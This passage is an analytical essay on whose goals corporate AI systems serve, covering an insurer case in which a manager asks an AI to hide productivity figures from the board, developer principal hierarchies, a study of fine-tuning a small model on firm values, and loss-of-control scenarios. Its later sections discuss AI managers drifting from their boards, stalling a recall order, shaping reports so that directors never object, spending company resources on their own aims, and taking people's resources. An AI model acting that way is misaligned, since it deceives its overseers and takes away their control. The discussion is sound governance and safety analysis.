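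Two of their examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out their race to avoid racial bias. The program learns to infer race from names and addresses, and its decisions are biased anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted wants. Mark builds a program that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible, finds that it is making politics more polarised, and leaves it running. The program does what Mark wants but harms other people, so this is a failure of social alignment.

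Suppose Mark is a middle manager, and the company's directors would have stopped the program if he had told them about the polarisation. The program is then aligned with Mark but not with his employer, and this conflict doesn't involve society. We can't use the distinction between operator and society to describe this case until we decide whether the operator is Mark or the company.

In large companies, instructions pass through several people before they reach an AI system. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of how the principal's intent is lost along chains of AI agents. If each handover loses 3 per cent of what the principal intended, five handovers lose 14 per cent and ten lose 26 per cent. The same arithmetic would apply if the first few links were a board, a chief executive and two layers of managers.

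The model probably makes a chain of managers look too reliable, because it treats each loss as a kind of accident, and managers don't distort instructions at random. If everyone between the board and the AI system wants a larger department, each distortion pushes the same way, and an observer at the end of the chain might conclude that the company wants to grow.

Even the right amount of supervision depends on whose losses count. In another of their models, reviewing an action costs *c*, an unreviewed action does expected harm *h*, and β measures how much worse the harm becomes as more actions go unreviewed, because errors spread. The cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

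(*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a review costs 10 and β is 1.5. If a bad staffing report costs the insurer 8 on average, it should leave only 8 per cent of them unreviewed. But if just 3 of that falls on the claims department's budget, a manager who looks only at his budget would leave 78 per cent unreviewed. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real firm, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the principal is a single organisation.

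### Forty more clerks

Suppose the insurer's claims department has 200 clerks, who each used to handle 1,000 claims a year. The company expects 240,000 claims next year, so the claims manager wants 40 more clerks. But since customers began to file online, each clerk can handle 1,250 claims a year, so 192 clerks would be enough. The manager asks an AI system to write the strongest possible case for 40 more and to leave out the new productivity figures, which he knows the board would want to see. If the report persuades the board, the extra clerks would cost the company 1.6 million dollars a year, at 40,000 dollars each.

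If the AI system is supposed to serve the company, its response depends on what that means.

| The system is loyal to | What it needs to know | What it does with the request |
|---|---|---|
| The manager instructing it | What he wants | Writes the report without the figures |
| The formal chain of authority | Who may decide what, and what the board has asked to see | Includes the figures, or asks someone with authority to omit them |
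| The company's stated purpose | What "serving policyholders" requires | Depends on whether it thinks policyholders need more clerks or lower premiums |
| The shareholders | What they want, and over what period | Includes the figures and probably argues against hiring |

A system that is loyal to the manager instructing it is the easiest to build. It also lets him test a bad argument in private, and nobody has to explain the company's politics to it. But the finance director will have an equally loyal system, which will look for reasons to cut the manager's request. Managers already slant their budget requests. If each of them has such a system, they may produce far more slanted arguments without the board learning any more about how many clerks the insurer needs.

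A system loyal to the chain of authority would not help the claims manager mislead the board, since he works for the board and has no right to mislead it. But the system would have to know which decisions the board has delegated, and companies rarely write them all down. A system that checked every doubtful instruction with a superior would be tiresome to work with, and managers might go back to writing their own reports. The rule also offers no protection against whoever is at the top. If the chief executive controls what the board sees, the system will help him do so.

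The stated purpose of "serving policyholders" seems to avoid this because it belongs to no particular manager, but it doesn't settle how much speed is worth. Employing more clerks might get policyholders their money sooner but would raise their premiums, so the AI system would have to decide for itself how many to employ. A system that took the purpose very seriously might even oppose a lawful dividend. It would then be enforcing a goal that the insurer's directors had announced but never meant to follow.

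Shareholders have a clearer interest in this case, since they pay for the unnecessary clerks. But they may disagree about other requests, and they have no authority to tell a claims clerk what to do. A system that acted on its own idea of the shareholders' interests could disobey the board they elected. It might also recommend delaying valid claims if it predicted that the savings would exceed the damage to the insurer's reputation.

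The claims manager's request doesn't clearly separate these last two loyalties, since both the board and the shareholders would want to see the figures. Suppose instead that the board has made a bad acquisition and tells the AI system to leave the details out of a letter to shareholders, as the law allows. The system would comply if it were loyal to the chain of authority, but not if it were loyal to shareholders.

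Formal authority seems the best default of the four, because it gives the system a person to ask when it is unsure. The others either let any manager use the company's name or require the system to work out what the company should want. But the system also needs a rule against deception. If it won't help anyone mislead their colleagues, it can refuse to write the claims manager's report even when it doesn't know whose goals the insurer pursues.

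### The developers' rules

Companies that make AI models must decide whose instructions the models follow. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators and users. An operator is a business that deploys Claude with its own instructions. Claude should treat those instructions much as an employee treats instructions from a fairly trusted employer, and follow even odd ones if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. It should normally treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. The operator can give users more or less trust, but it can't turn Claude against their basic interests.

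The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, and a developer's instructions outrank a user's. The developer is usually the business building on the model.

Both documents rank people mainly by the role in which they address the model, which may have little to do with their rank at work. At the insurer, somebody in the computing department might write the operator's instructions, while the claims manager types his request as a user. If the chairman of the board typed a question into the same program, he would also be a user, and the computing department's instructions would normally outrank his.

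The constitution does allow an operator to tell Claude which users to prioritise, and to give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its resources. The insurer could therefore let claims managers ask for staff but not decide which figures the board sees. This is sensible if somebody thinks of it in advance. It also gives considerable power to the person who writes the operator's instructions, who may work for one of the departments in the dispute.

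Anthropic's rules on honesty may help more here than its ranking of principals. Under the constitution, Claude may write a persuasive essay, since everyone involved can understand that it is one-sided, but should act like a conscientious professional, who doesn't deceive third parties for a principal. Claude could therefore help the claims manager argue for more clerks, but should presumably object to hiding the figures in a report that the board will take as complete. An ordinary budget request, which the finance director already expects to be slanted, falls between these cases. An AI system that has never worked at the insurer may be unable to predict how readers there will interpret such a request.

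### Writing a firm's priorities into a model

A company could also try to build its priorities into the model. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. They made it the manager of an imaginary firm and gave it 1,000 decisions about wages, prices and output, or spending on benefits to society. Each decision had two to five options, with figures for how much shareholders, employees, consumers and society would gain from each option.

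From the model's choices, Foster and Rawski estimated how much weight it gave to each group. They assumed that it was trying, with some random error, to maximise

(θ₁*W*₁^ρ + θ₂*W*₂^ρ + θ₃*W*₃^ρ + θ₄*W*₄^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where each *W* is the welfare of one group and each θ is the weight on that group. The weights add up to 1. The number ρ measures how readily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another, and when it is 1, the formula is just a weighted sum.

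The researchers first gave the model no information about the firm. Next, they described the firm in the prompt as profit-maximising, as balancing everyone's welfare, or as a non-profit. Finally, they further trained (fine-tuned) three copies of the model on 10,000 example decisions for each type of firm. The examples rewarded the choice that fitted a set of target weights.

| Version of the model | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
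|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the firm | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Profit-maximising, prompted | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Profit-maximising, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| *Target* | *1.00* | *0.00* | *0.00* | *0.00* |
| Balanced, prompted | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Balanced, fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| *Target* | *0.25* | *0.25* | *0.25* | *0.25* |
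| Non-profit, prompted | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Non-profit, fine-tuned | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| *Target* | *0.00* | *0.40* | *0.40* | *0.20* |

When the prompt gave no information about the firm, the model put slightly more weight on employees than on shareholders. Suppose the model can raise wages by 100, which costs shareholders 100, and take ρ as 1 for simplicity. The employees' gain adds 38 to the model's total and the shareholders' loss subtracts 34, so the model approves the raise. When the prompt describes a profit-maximising firm, the gain adds 41 and the loss subtracts 57, so the model rejects the raise.

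Prompting therefore worked best for the profit-maximising firm and did much less for the others. The model that Foster and Rawski told to balance everyone's welfare still gave employees more than three times as much weight as consumers, and the non-profit's model still gave shareholders nearly as much weight as it had before.

Fine-tuning brought the weights closer to their targets overall, but they still fell short. The profit-maximising copy put about a quarter of its weight on employees, although its training examples put none there. In the non-profit's copy, the weight on employees was further from its target than with a prompt alone. Foster and Rawski describe the support for their fine-tuning hypothesis as mixed. Current models may follow such instructions far more closely than a small one from 2024, so the size of the gaps matters less than being able to measure them.

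The method would help a board check whose interests its AI system serves. Foster and Rawski argue that a firm could spend less on bonuses and other incentives if it paid once to design its agent's preferences. The remaining agency problem would then come from errors in transferring the firm's values to the model.

But somebody has to choose the weights. Foster and Rawski acknowledge that their method assumes leaders can state coherent priorities in advance, while in organisations priorities often emerge from disputes. If Cyert and March were right, the insurer's managers work together partly because nobody makes them say how much profit they would give up for faster payment. If the heads of finance and claims had to agree on four weights that add up to 1, they would have to settle an argument they had been avoiding for years, or let the chief executive settle it. The model would then follow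 the winner's priorities, and the losers would find it harder to get around them than they had with human clerks.

### Assistants that agree, object or offer several views

Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, consider general assistants that employees use to write, plan and think. They argue that every such assistant has a perspective that comes from its training data and its developer's choices, and that a firm should choose this perspective deliberately. They propose three strategies.

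A supportive assistant reinforces the firm's stated mission. In a company that prizes speed, it might help a manager set deadlines while warning him about exhausted staff. But it may flatter whoever is in charge and make a bad policy sound reasonable. Employees may also find it harder to object when the company's software keeps agreeing with their boss.

An adversarial assistant looks for weaknesses in a plan. It takes the company's values as given and checks whether the plan serves them, for example by pointing out that a rushed product launch could put customers' privacy at risk. Broestl and colleagues suggest that it could raise objections that junior staff are afraid to raise. Jackall's managers, who learned to tell their bosses what they wanted to hear, might have benefited from such an assistant. But staff could lose the habit of objecting, and constant criticism might discourage people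 from proposing anything new.

A diverse assistant presents the views of several parties. When asked about a budget, it might give the arguments for higher shareholder returns, more employee training, better customer service and less environmental harm. This could slow decisions, and managers might pick whichever argument suited them or blame the complexity of the choice when things went wrong.

At the insurer, a supportive assistant would probably write the claims manager's report, since he could describe hiring more clerks as part of serving policyholders. An adversarial one would ask why the productivity figures were missing. A diverse one would set out what the finance director and the board might say, but the manager could delete it. The adversarial assistant therefore looks most useful to the board, but the claims manager would be using it, and he could stop using it. Broestl and colleagues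 argue for these strategies without testing them, so nobody knows which effects would be large.

They also point out that many firms have little control over an assistant's perspective, because they buy the assistant more or less ready-made. Sometimes employees use AI tools that the firm hasn't approved, which security specialists call "shadow AI". Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by IBM, in which only 37 per cent of organisations that had suffered a data breach had a policy for governing AI. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI also lost about 670,000 dollars more per breach than those with little. Organisations that have had a breach are probably less careful than most, but the figures suggest that employees often make decisions about AI that directors may believe are their own.

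The IBM figures concern the cost of breaches, so they don't show who gains when a firm adopts AI. Williamson's theory suggests that who gains depends partly on who chooses the software. A claims manager who values staff for their own sake would welcome a program that writes requests to hire clerks and find fault with one that replaces them. A finance director might do the reverse. One could test this by comparing the software managers buy when their pay depends on the size of their department with what they buy when it depends on profit. If the two groups chose different software, we would learn more about a company's managers than about the company from its adoption of AI.

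### Whether the law already has the answer

A lawyer might find this unnecessarily complicated, since the principal is the corporation. Its board delegates powers to executives, who delegate some of them further. The claims manager has authority to ask for clerks but not to deceive the people he reports to. His AI system should therefore help him with the request but not with the deception, as a human clerk should. For centuries, clerks have usually managed to follow company orders passed down through layers of self-interested managers without a theory of group agency.

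This strong reply explains why formal authority is a good default. Applying the law also requires knowing only who may decide for a firm, not what the firm really wants.

Agency law is harder to apply to AI agents than to people. The standard American statement of that law, which Kolt quotes, describes a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other consents. It is doubtful that software can consent. Hadfield and Koh add that the law usually makes a principal liable only for acts within the agent's actual authority, which the principal has granted, or apparent authority, which an outsider could reasonably believe the principal had granted. It is hard to say what lies within an AI agent's authority when its only instruction was to make a million dollars.

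Hadfield and Koh suggest that the law could require every AI agent to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. An injured customer would then know whom to sue. But if two managers gave the AI system conflicting instructions, registration wouldn't settle which of them it should obey, because the same company would be liable either way.

Courts also have an advantage over the AI system because they decide afterwards, with the emails and minutes in front of them. A human clerk who doubted the claims manager's report could ask a colleague whether the board knew about the productivity figures, or remember what happened the last time somebody hid them. The AI system may have only the manager's request and a few paragraphs from the computing department. An insurer that wants its AI system to respect the chain of authority will have to tell it what that chain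 is and give it someone other than the claims manager to ask.

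## What would happen to a firm's goals if AI did the managing

Nobody can yet study a large company managed entirely by AI systems, so arguments about what such a company would do rest on scenarios. A scenario can show whether a chain of events makes sense, but not how likely it is.

As of late 2026, AI systems do some managerial work, such as drafting reports and assigning tasks to other software, but people still hold formal authority. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must be human, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). A director can satisfy this rule and still approve whatever an AI system recommends. Measuring how much managing AI does would therefore require counting the decisions that no person reviewed.

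### Two expectations

The insurer's claims manager wanted 240 clerks when 192 were enough. Suppose he is replaced by an AI system whose rewards don't depend on the size of the department. It requests 192 clerks, which saves $1.92 million a year over his plan. If most of a company's waste comes from managers like him, replacing them with such systems would give owners back much of what Berle and Means thought owners had lost.

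But suppose the insurer delays valid claims because insurers that pay promptly have lost business. Any new managers would face the same pressure, and AI managers might resist it less. A human clerk can quietly pay a claim early, talk to a journalist or resign. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back because they could leave. An AI system can refuse a task, but Shen and colleagues found that other agents worked around the ones that refused.

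Refusals would have more effect if most insurers used the same model and its developer had trained it not to delay valid claims. An insurer using that model could then gain an advantage from delays only by switching to another one, so the developer's rule would work rather like a regulation.

Both expectations could come true at one company. The insurer might save money on clerks and delay more claims, and its shareholders might be content with both. The expectations conflict only where competition rewards something the owners don't want, such as hoarding cash they would rather receive as dividends.

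### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described an extreme case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted online in March 2021. In his story, software analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at all levels, including some chief executives. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can agree on deals faster than companies run by people. Critch calls this network the "production web". Its companies soon retire their human workers on generous terms.

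For a while people do well, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. The boards still exist, but the directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. In the end the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, and people die out.

Critch tells the story three times with the same ending. In one version software replaces the engineers before the managers, and in another the banks automate too instead of losing the web's business. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it leads to the same result whoever carries out each step, just as a group walking to a restaurant will get there no matter who is in front. He avoids calling the process an agent, so his view is a form of the market selection answer. His three versions amount to an imaginary replacement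 test, but he wrote all the endings himself, so their agreement isn't evidence about real companies.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked in the comments on the post why the shareholders would lose out. A company whose systems are all aligned with its shareholders will still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it can. Competition therefore explains why the company makes so much steel, but not why its shareholders never get the proceeds. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was going wrong.

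Critch answered that the board would have told the automated chief executive to stop asking. At first it checks its plans with the directors, but these meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to consult them less. It may warn them that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well, but they tell it to carry on because their rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, and competition law may make it hard for them to agree on a limit.

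Suppose there are two insurers, and a board's reviews prevent mistakes but take time. The table shows what each insurer's owners would gain in a year.

| | B keeps its reviews | B drops its reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its reviews | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| A drops its reviews | A 12, B 5 | A 8, B 8 |

Whatever B does, A's owners gain if A drops its reviews, and the same is true for B. Both insurers therefore drop them, and their owners get 8 instead of 10. An AI system that was perfectly loyal to A's owners might recommend dropping the reviews, so loyalty alone doesn't prevent the problem. But owners who get 8 are still doing fairly well. For the story to end as it does, that figure would have to keep falling to zero without anyone being able to stop it.

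Christiano replied that a system is badly misaligned if it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the directors want. If it takes their property and won't give it back when they ask, it isn't serving them, however quickly it works. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. A system that decides as the directors would wish 99.99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000 decisions without a lapse, and almost no chance of making a million. This is alarming mainly when a mistake can't be undone, since a board can correct the others.

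They also disagreed about what it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He estimated that if he saved 95 per cent of his income and everyone else saved 99 per cent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to savings, his share would fall by less than a third.) Dividends work in a similar way. Suppose one insurer reinvests all its profit and grows by 10 per cent a year, while an equally large rival pays a tenth of its profit to shareholders and grows by 9 per cent. After fifty years of paying dividends, the rival still has 39 per cent of their combined business.

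Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He worried more about the early years, when companies that cared only about production might get ahead and others might copy them or invest in them. He also thought that the production-minded parts of rival companies, or rival countries, might cooperate better with one another than their owners could. Christiano asked for an example, since a firm that gave its methods to competitors would fall behind. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Any profit-seeking firms would make that deal, so it gives no advantage to those that care only about production.

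Another participant doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Someone who owns shares in two insurers may lose money if one ruins the other, and a shareholder may profit from a nearby factory whose smoke makes him ill. An AI system that maximized a company's share price might therefore harm its shareholders.

### What would settle the disagreement

Critch's ending happens only if supervision slows companies so much that those which keep it lose, AI systems drift from their boards' wishes when supervision weakens, and boards and governments fail to stop this. Christiano mainly denies that well-aligned systems would drift. For him to be right, it must be possible to build systems that keep serving their owners when nobody is watching, without making them much less competitive.

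Ordering automated companies to change course would test Christiano's and Critch's views better than comparing profits, because both men could expect loosely supervised companies to be faster. Suppose the boards of a hundred such companies had spent five years supervising their systems, some every month and others hardly at all, and then told them to stop expanding and pay a large dividend. If the loosely supervised systems paid as promptly as the others, Christiano would probably be right about drift. If they stalled, or had tied up the money in contracts that nobody could cancel, Critch's account would be more plausible.

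If the companies that paid the dividend soon lost their business to companies that didn't, other boards might be too frightened to give the same order. Competition could then keep owners from using their control, even though every AI system would have obeyed them.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose control even without competition. It treats a human override as an obstacle to an AI system's goal, whatever that goal is. A single system that correctly aimed at people's welfare might therefore leave them with authority in name only. At the insurer, it might write its reports so that the directors never saw a reason to object. If this is right, even an insurer with no rivals could fail the recall test, and limiting competition wouldn't be enough to keep people in control.

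### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly by being necessary. The insurer needs clerks, who will leave if it treats them badly enough, and customers, who can pay for policies mostly because other firms pay them wages. In the United States, labour receives around 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy.

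Whether the insurer's goal came from its owners, its chief executive, its managers or competition, it had to be one that clerks would work for and customers would pay for. If AI does the work, the insurer doesn't need the clerks, and fewer people may be able to afford its policies. It might then earn more by insuring data centres.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into giving up oversight, as in Critch's story. They add that the losses in different institutions would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the law, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

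People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose their combined income doubles from 100 to 200 while the economy grows from 100 to 2,000. They can buy more, but they direct only a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy. If those prices rise fivefold, an income of 200 buys only as much land or energy as 40 did before.

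### People would still own the companies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives the most direct reply, which is that people without wages would still have income from the capital they own. If nobody earns wages and AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have aligned AI invest it for them. Competition doesn't require anyone to give AI systems property, because owners can let their systems make money for them without supervision.

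The notes therefore predict that a few people will become extremely powerful, rather than that everyone will lose power. They include a guess that everyone losing power despite good alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. On this view, firms would serve their owners more faithfully than in Means's day, but most people would own very little.

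The separation of ownership from control that Means described is a reason for caution. Shareholders with little control can still do well, and investors today buy shares in companies they barely understand, partly because human managers need new capital, fear dismissal and can go to prison. An automated company that paid for its own growth would not need new capital, and its AI managers might not fear anything. Owners would then depend much more on alignment and on their legal power to replace the system.

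*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives less reason for hope about property rights. In its model, property and trade protect people only while the value AI gets from people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 5 units, and AI would lose 3 without their work and another 4 in a conflict. AI would gain 5 and lose 7 by taking the units, so people keep them. If their work became worthless to AI and it would lose only 2 in a conflict, their property would no longer be safe.

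This calculation makes sense for AI systems that want resources for themselves, but a system that wanted its owners to prosper would have no reason to make it. The model is therefore a strong argument against relying on property law alone, but a weak one if AI systems are assumed to be aligned. Even in the model, laws would protect people if they still bound AI after people had lost their bargaining power.

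*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a shareholder who wants a reliable pension doesn't need to know how the insurer handles claims, as long as the money arrives and she can do something if it doesn't.

Some gradual scenarios don't explain why owners would fail to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, describes one by Krook (2025) in which AI systems come to run society and people never challenge them. The notes on Kulveit and colleagues offer a possible reason. Companies sell AI that flatters its users, and customers who would rather not hear about distant dangers choose it. People gradually come to think it reasonable for AI to spend resources on aims of its own, partly because this belief excuses what they already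 do. The insurer's chairman might have full legal power to change the company's course but rely on an assistant he chose because it agreed with him.

According to the same notes, leaders probably would not let this go very far. If a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and governments, they will deal with one another repeatedly. In the example of the two insurers, A gains 2 in the year it drops its reviews, but loses 2 a year once B has followed. Truthful AI advisers could point this out to both boards. Agreement would be harder among hundreds of companies, where each could hope that the others would bear the cost.

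### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. They propose this because AI agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish, which may make it impossible to tell which one caused an accident. An injured person could sue the A-corp without identifying the agent, and a register would connect each A-corp to its human owners.

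An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and the law would recognise an act as the company's only if somebody used that key or a permission derived from it. The manager could let one agent spend up to 100 dollars and let another read the accounts without changing them. If it gave an agent too much power, the company would have to accept the consequences.

Arbel and colleagues expect this to produce stable goals. An AI agent can't pursue any goal without computing power, which costs money, and the money belongs to the A-corp. A manager that shares its main key with an agent with different goals could lose everything. It should therefore share the key only with agents whose goals match its own, and give the others narrow tasks. Founders of ordinary companies similarly look for partners who share their vision, but will hire a stock clerk who doesn't.

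AI managers will sometimes misjudge one another, and Arbel and colleagues rely on market selection to deal with those cases. If two agents with opposed goals both had full access to a company's money, each would hurry to spend it before the other did, and the company would fail. After enough such failures, the surviving A-corps should be those that pursue one coherent set of goals.

This last step repeats the selection argument about ordinary firms and has some of the same gaps. Human firms have competed for centuries, yet many still resemble Cyert and March's coalition of members with conflicting goals, so a firm can evidently survive without coherent goals. Selection might be harsher on A-corps, because a rogue agent could empty the company's account in seconds, which a rebellious head of claims couldn't do. Software can also be copied exactly, so differences between firms would last long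 enough for selection to act on them. But selection would also act on the agents inside each A-corp, and might favour those that are good at obtaining permissions over those that use them well.

Even a coherent A-corp might not serve its owners, in which case AI management would have brought back the principal-agent problem. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match those of its senior AI managers. They acknowledge that an owner who disliked those goals might take out the money and close the company. But if the company was doing well, he might prefer to let the managers spend some of its resources on their own aims. Such spending would be a perk in Jensen and Meckling's sense. If an A-corp earns 100 and its manager spends 10 on a private project, the owner will keep that manager as long as any replacement would leave him with less than 90.

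Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by saying that governments could tax them and share out the money, and that people would still be able to vote. But these taxes could leave a state getting most of its revenue from AI, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The reply works only if voters secure their share while the government still needs them for something other than revenue.

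### How far a company resembles an AI system

In an online discussion of the analogy between corporations and AI, one participant imagined a gym chain whose phone menu made it very hard to cancel a membership, though nobody had planned it that way. The company tracked cancellations, so the staff tried one menu after another and kept those that reduced the number. Another participant replied that an unscrupulous chief executive could have designed the menu on purpose, and that the company would have done at least as well.

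An AI system running the insurer's telephone line could test more menus in a night than its staff could in a year. If the company measured success by how few people made claims, the system would soon find the menus that made callers give up. No employee would hear angry callers and wonder whether to continue. The measure would become the operative goal faster and with fewer exceptions, so whoever chose it would have more influence than before, perhaps without knowing it.

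The analogy is weaker where it ignores that companies are made up of people, who usually have some sympathy for those outside the company. This sympathy limits what the company will do even when its procedures are bad. AI managers would provide a similar limit only if their developers had trained them to care about outsiders or to refuse to harm them.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that neither companies nor AI should be treated as minds. It groups large language models with markets and bureaucracies as social technologies, which reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can act on, such as prices and official statistics. On this view none of them has intentions, though people have long talked as if bureaucracies and markets did. An AI manager would then bring no goal of its own to the insurer, but it would change which facts reached decision-makers.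 It might also handle common claims well and rare ones badly, since models trained for good average results can fail in unusual cases without warning. A policyholder with a rare illness might wait months for her money without anyone intending the delay.

Arbel and colleagues count anything as an agent if it behaves as though it pursued goals, so they could accept that AI has no conscious intentions. They still expect AI managers to go beyond summarizing facts and guard a company's money for the sake of those goals. If an AI manager kept protecting money for an old goal after its instructions had changed, it would have become another party in the firm's coalition.

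Other researchers compare a company's mission statement with the principles that developers give an AI model. They suggest that many companies first rule out whatever plainly conflicts with the mission, then choose whichever remaining option brings the most profit, power or prestige. The insurer's managers may have ignored the words "serving policyholders" for years, but an AI system trained to follow written instructions might act on them. The insurer's stated goal could then become its operative goal for the first time, if the board allowed it and the insurer could afford to pay claims promptly while its competitors did not.
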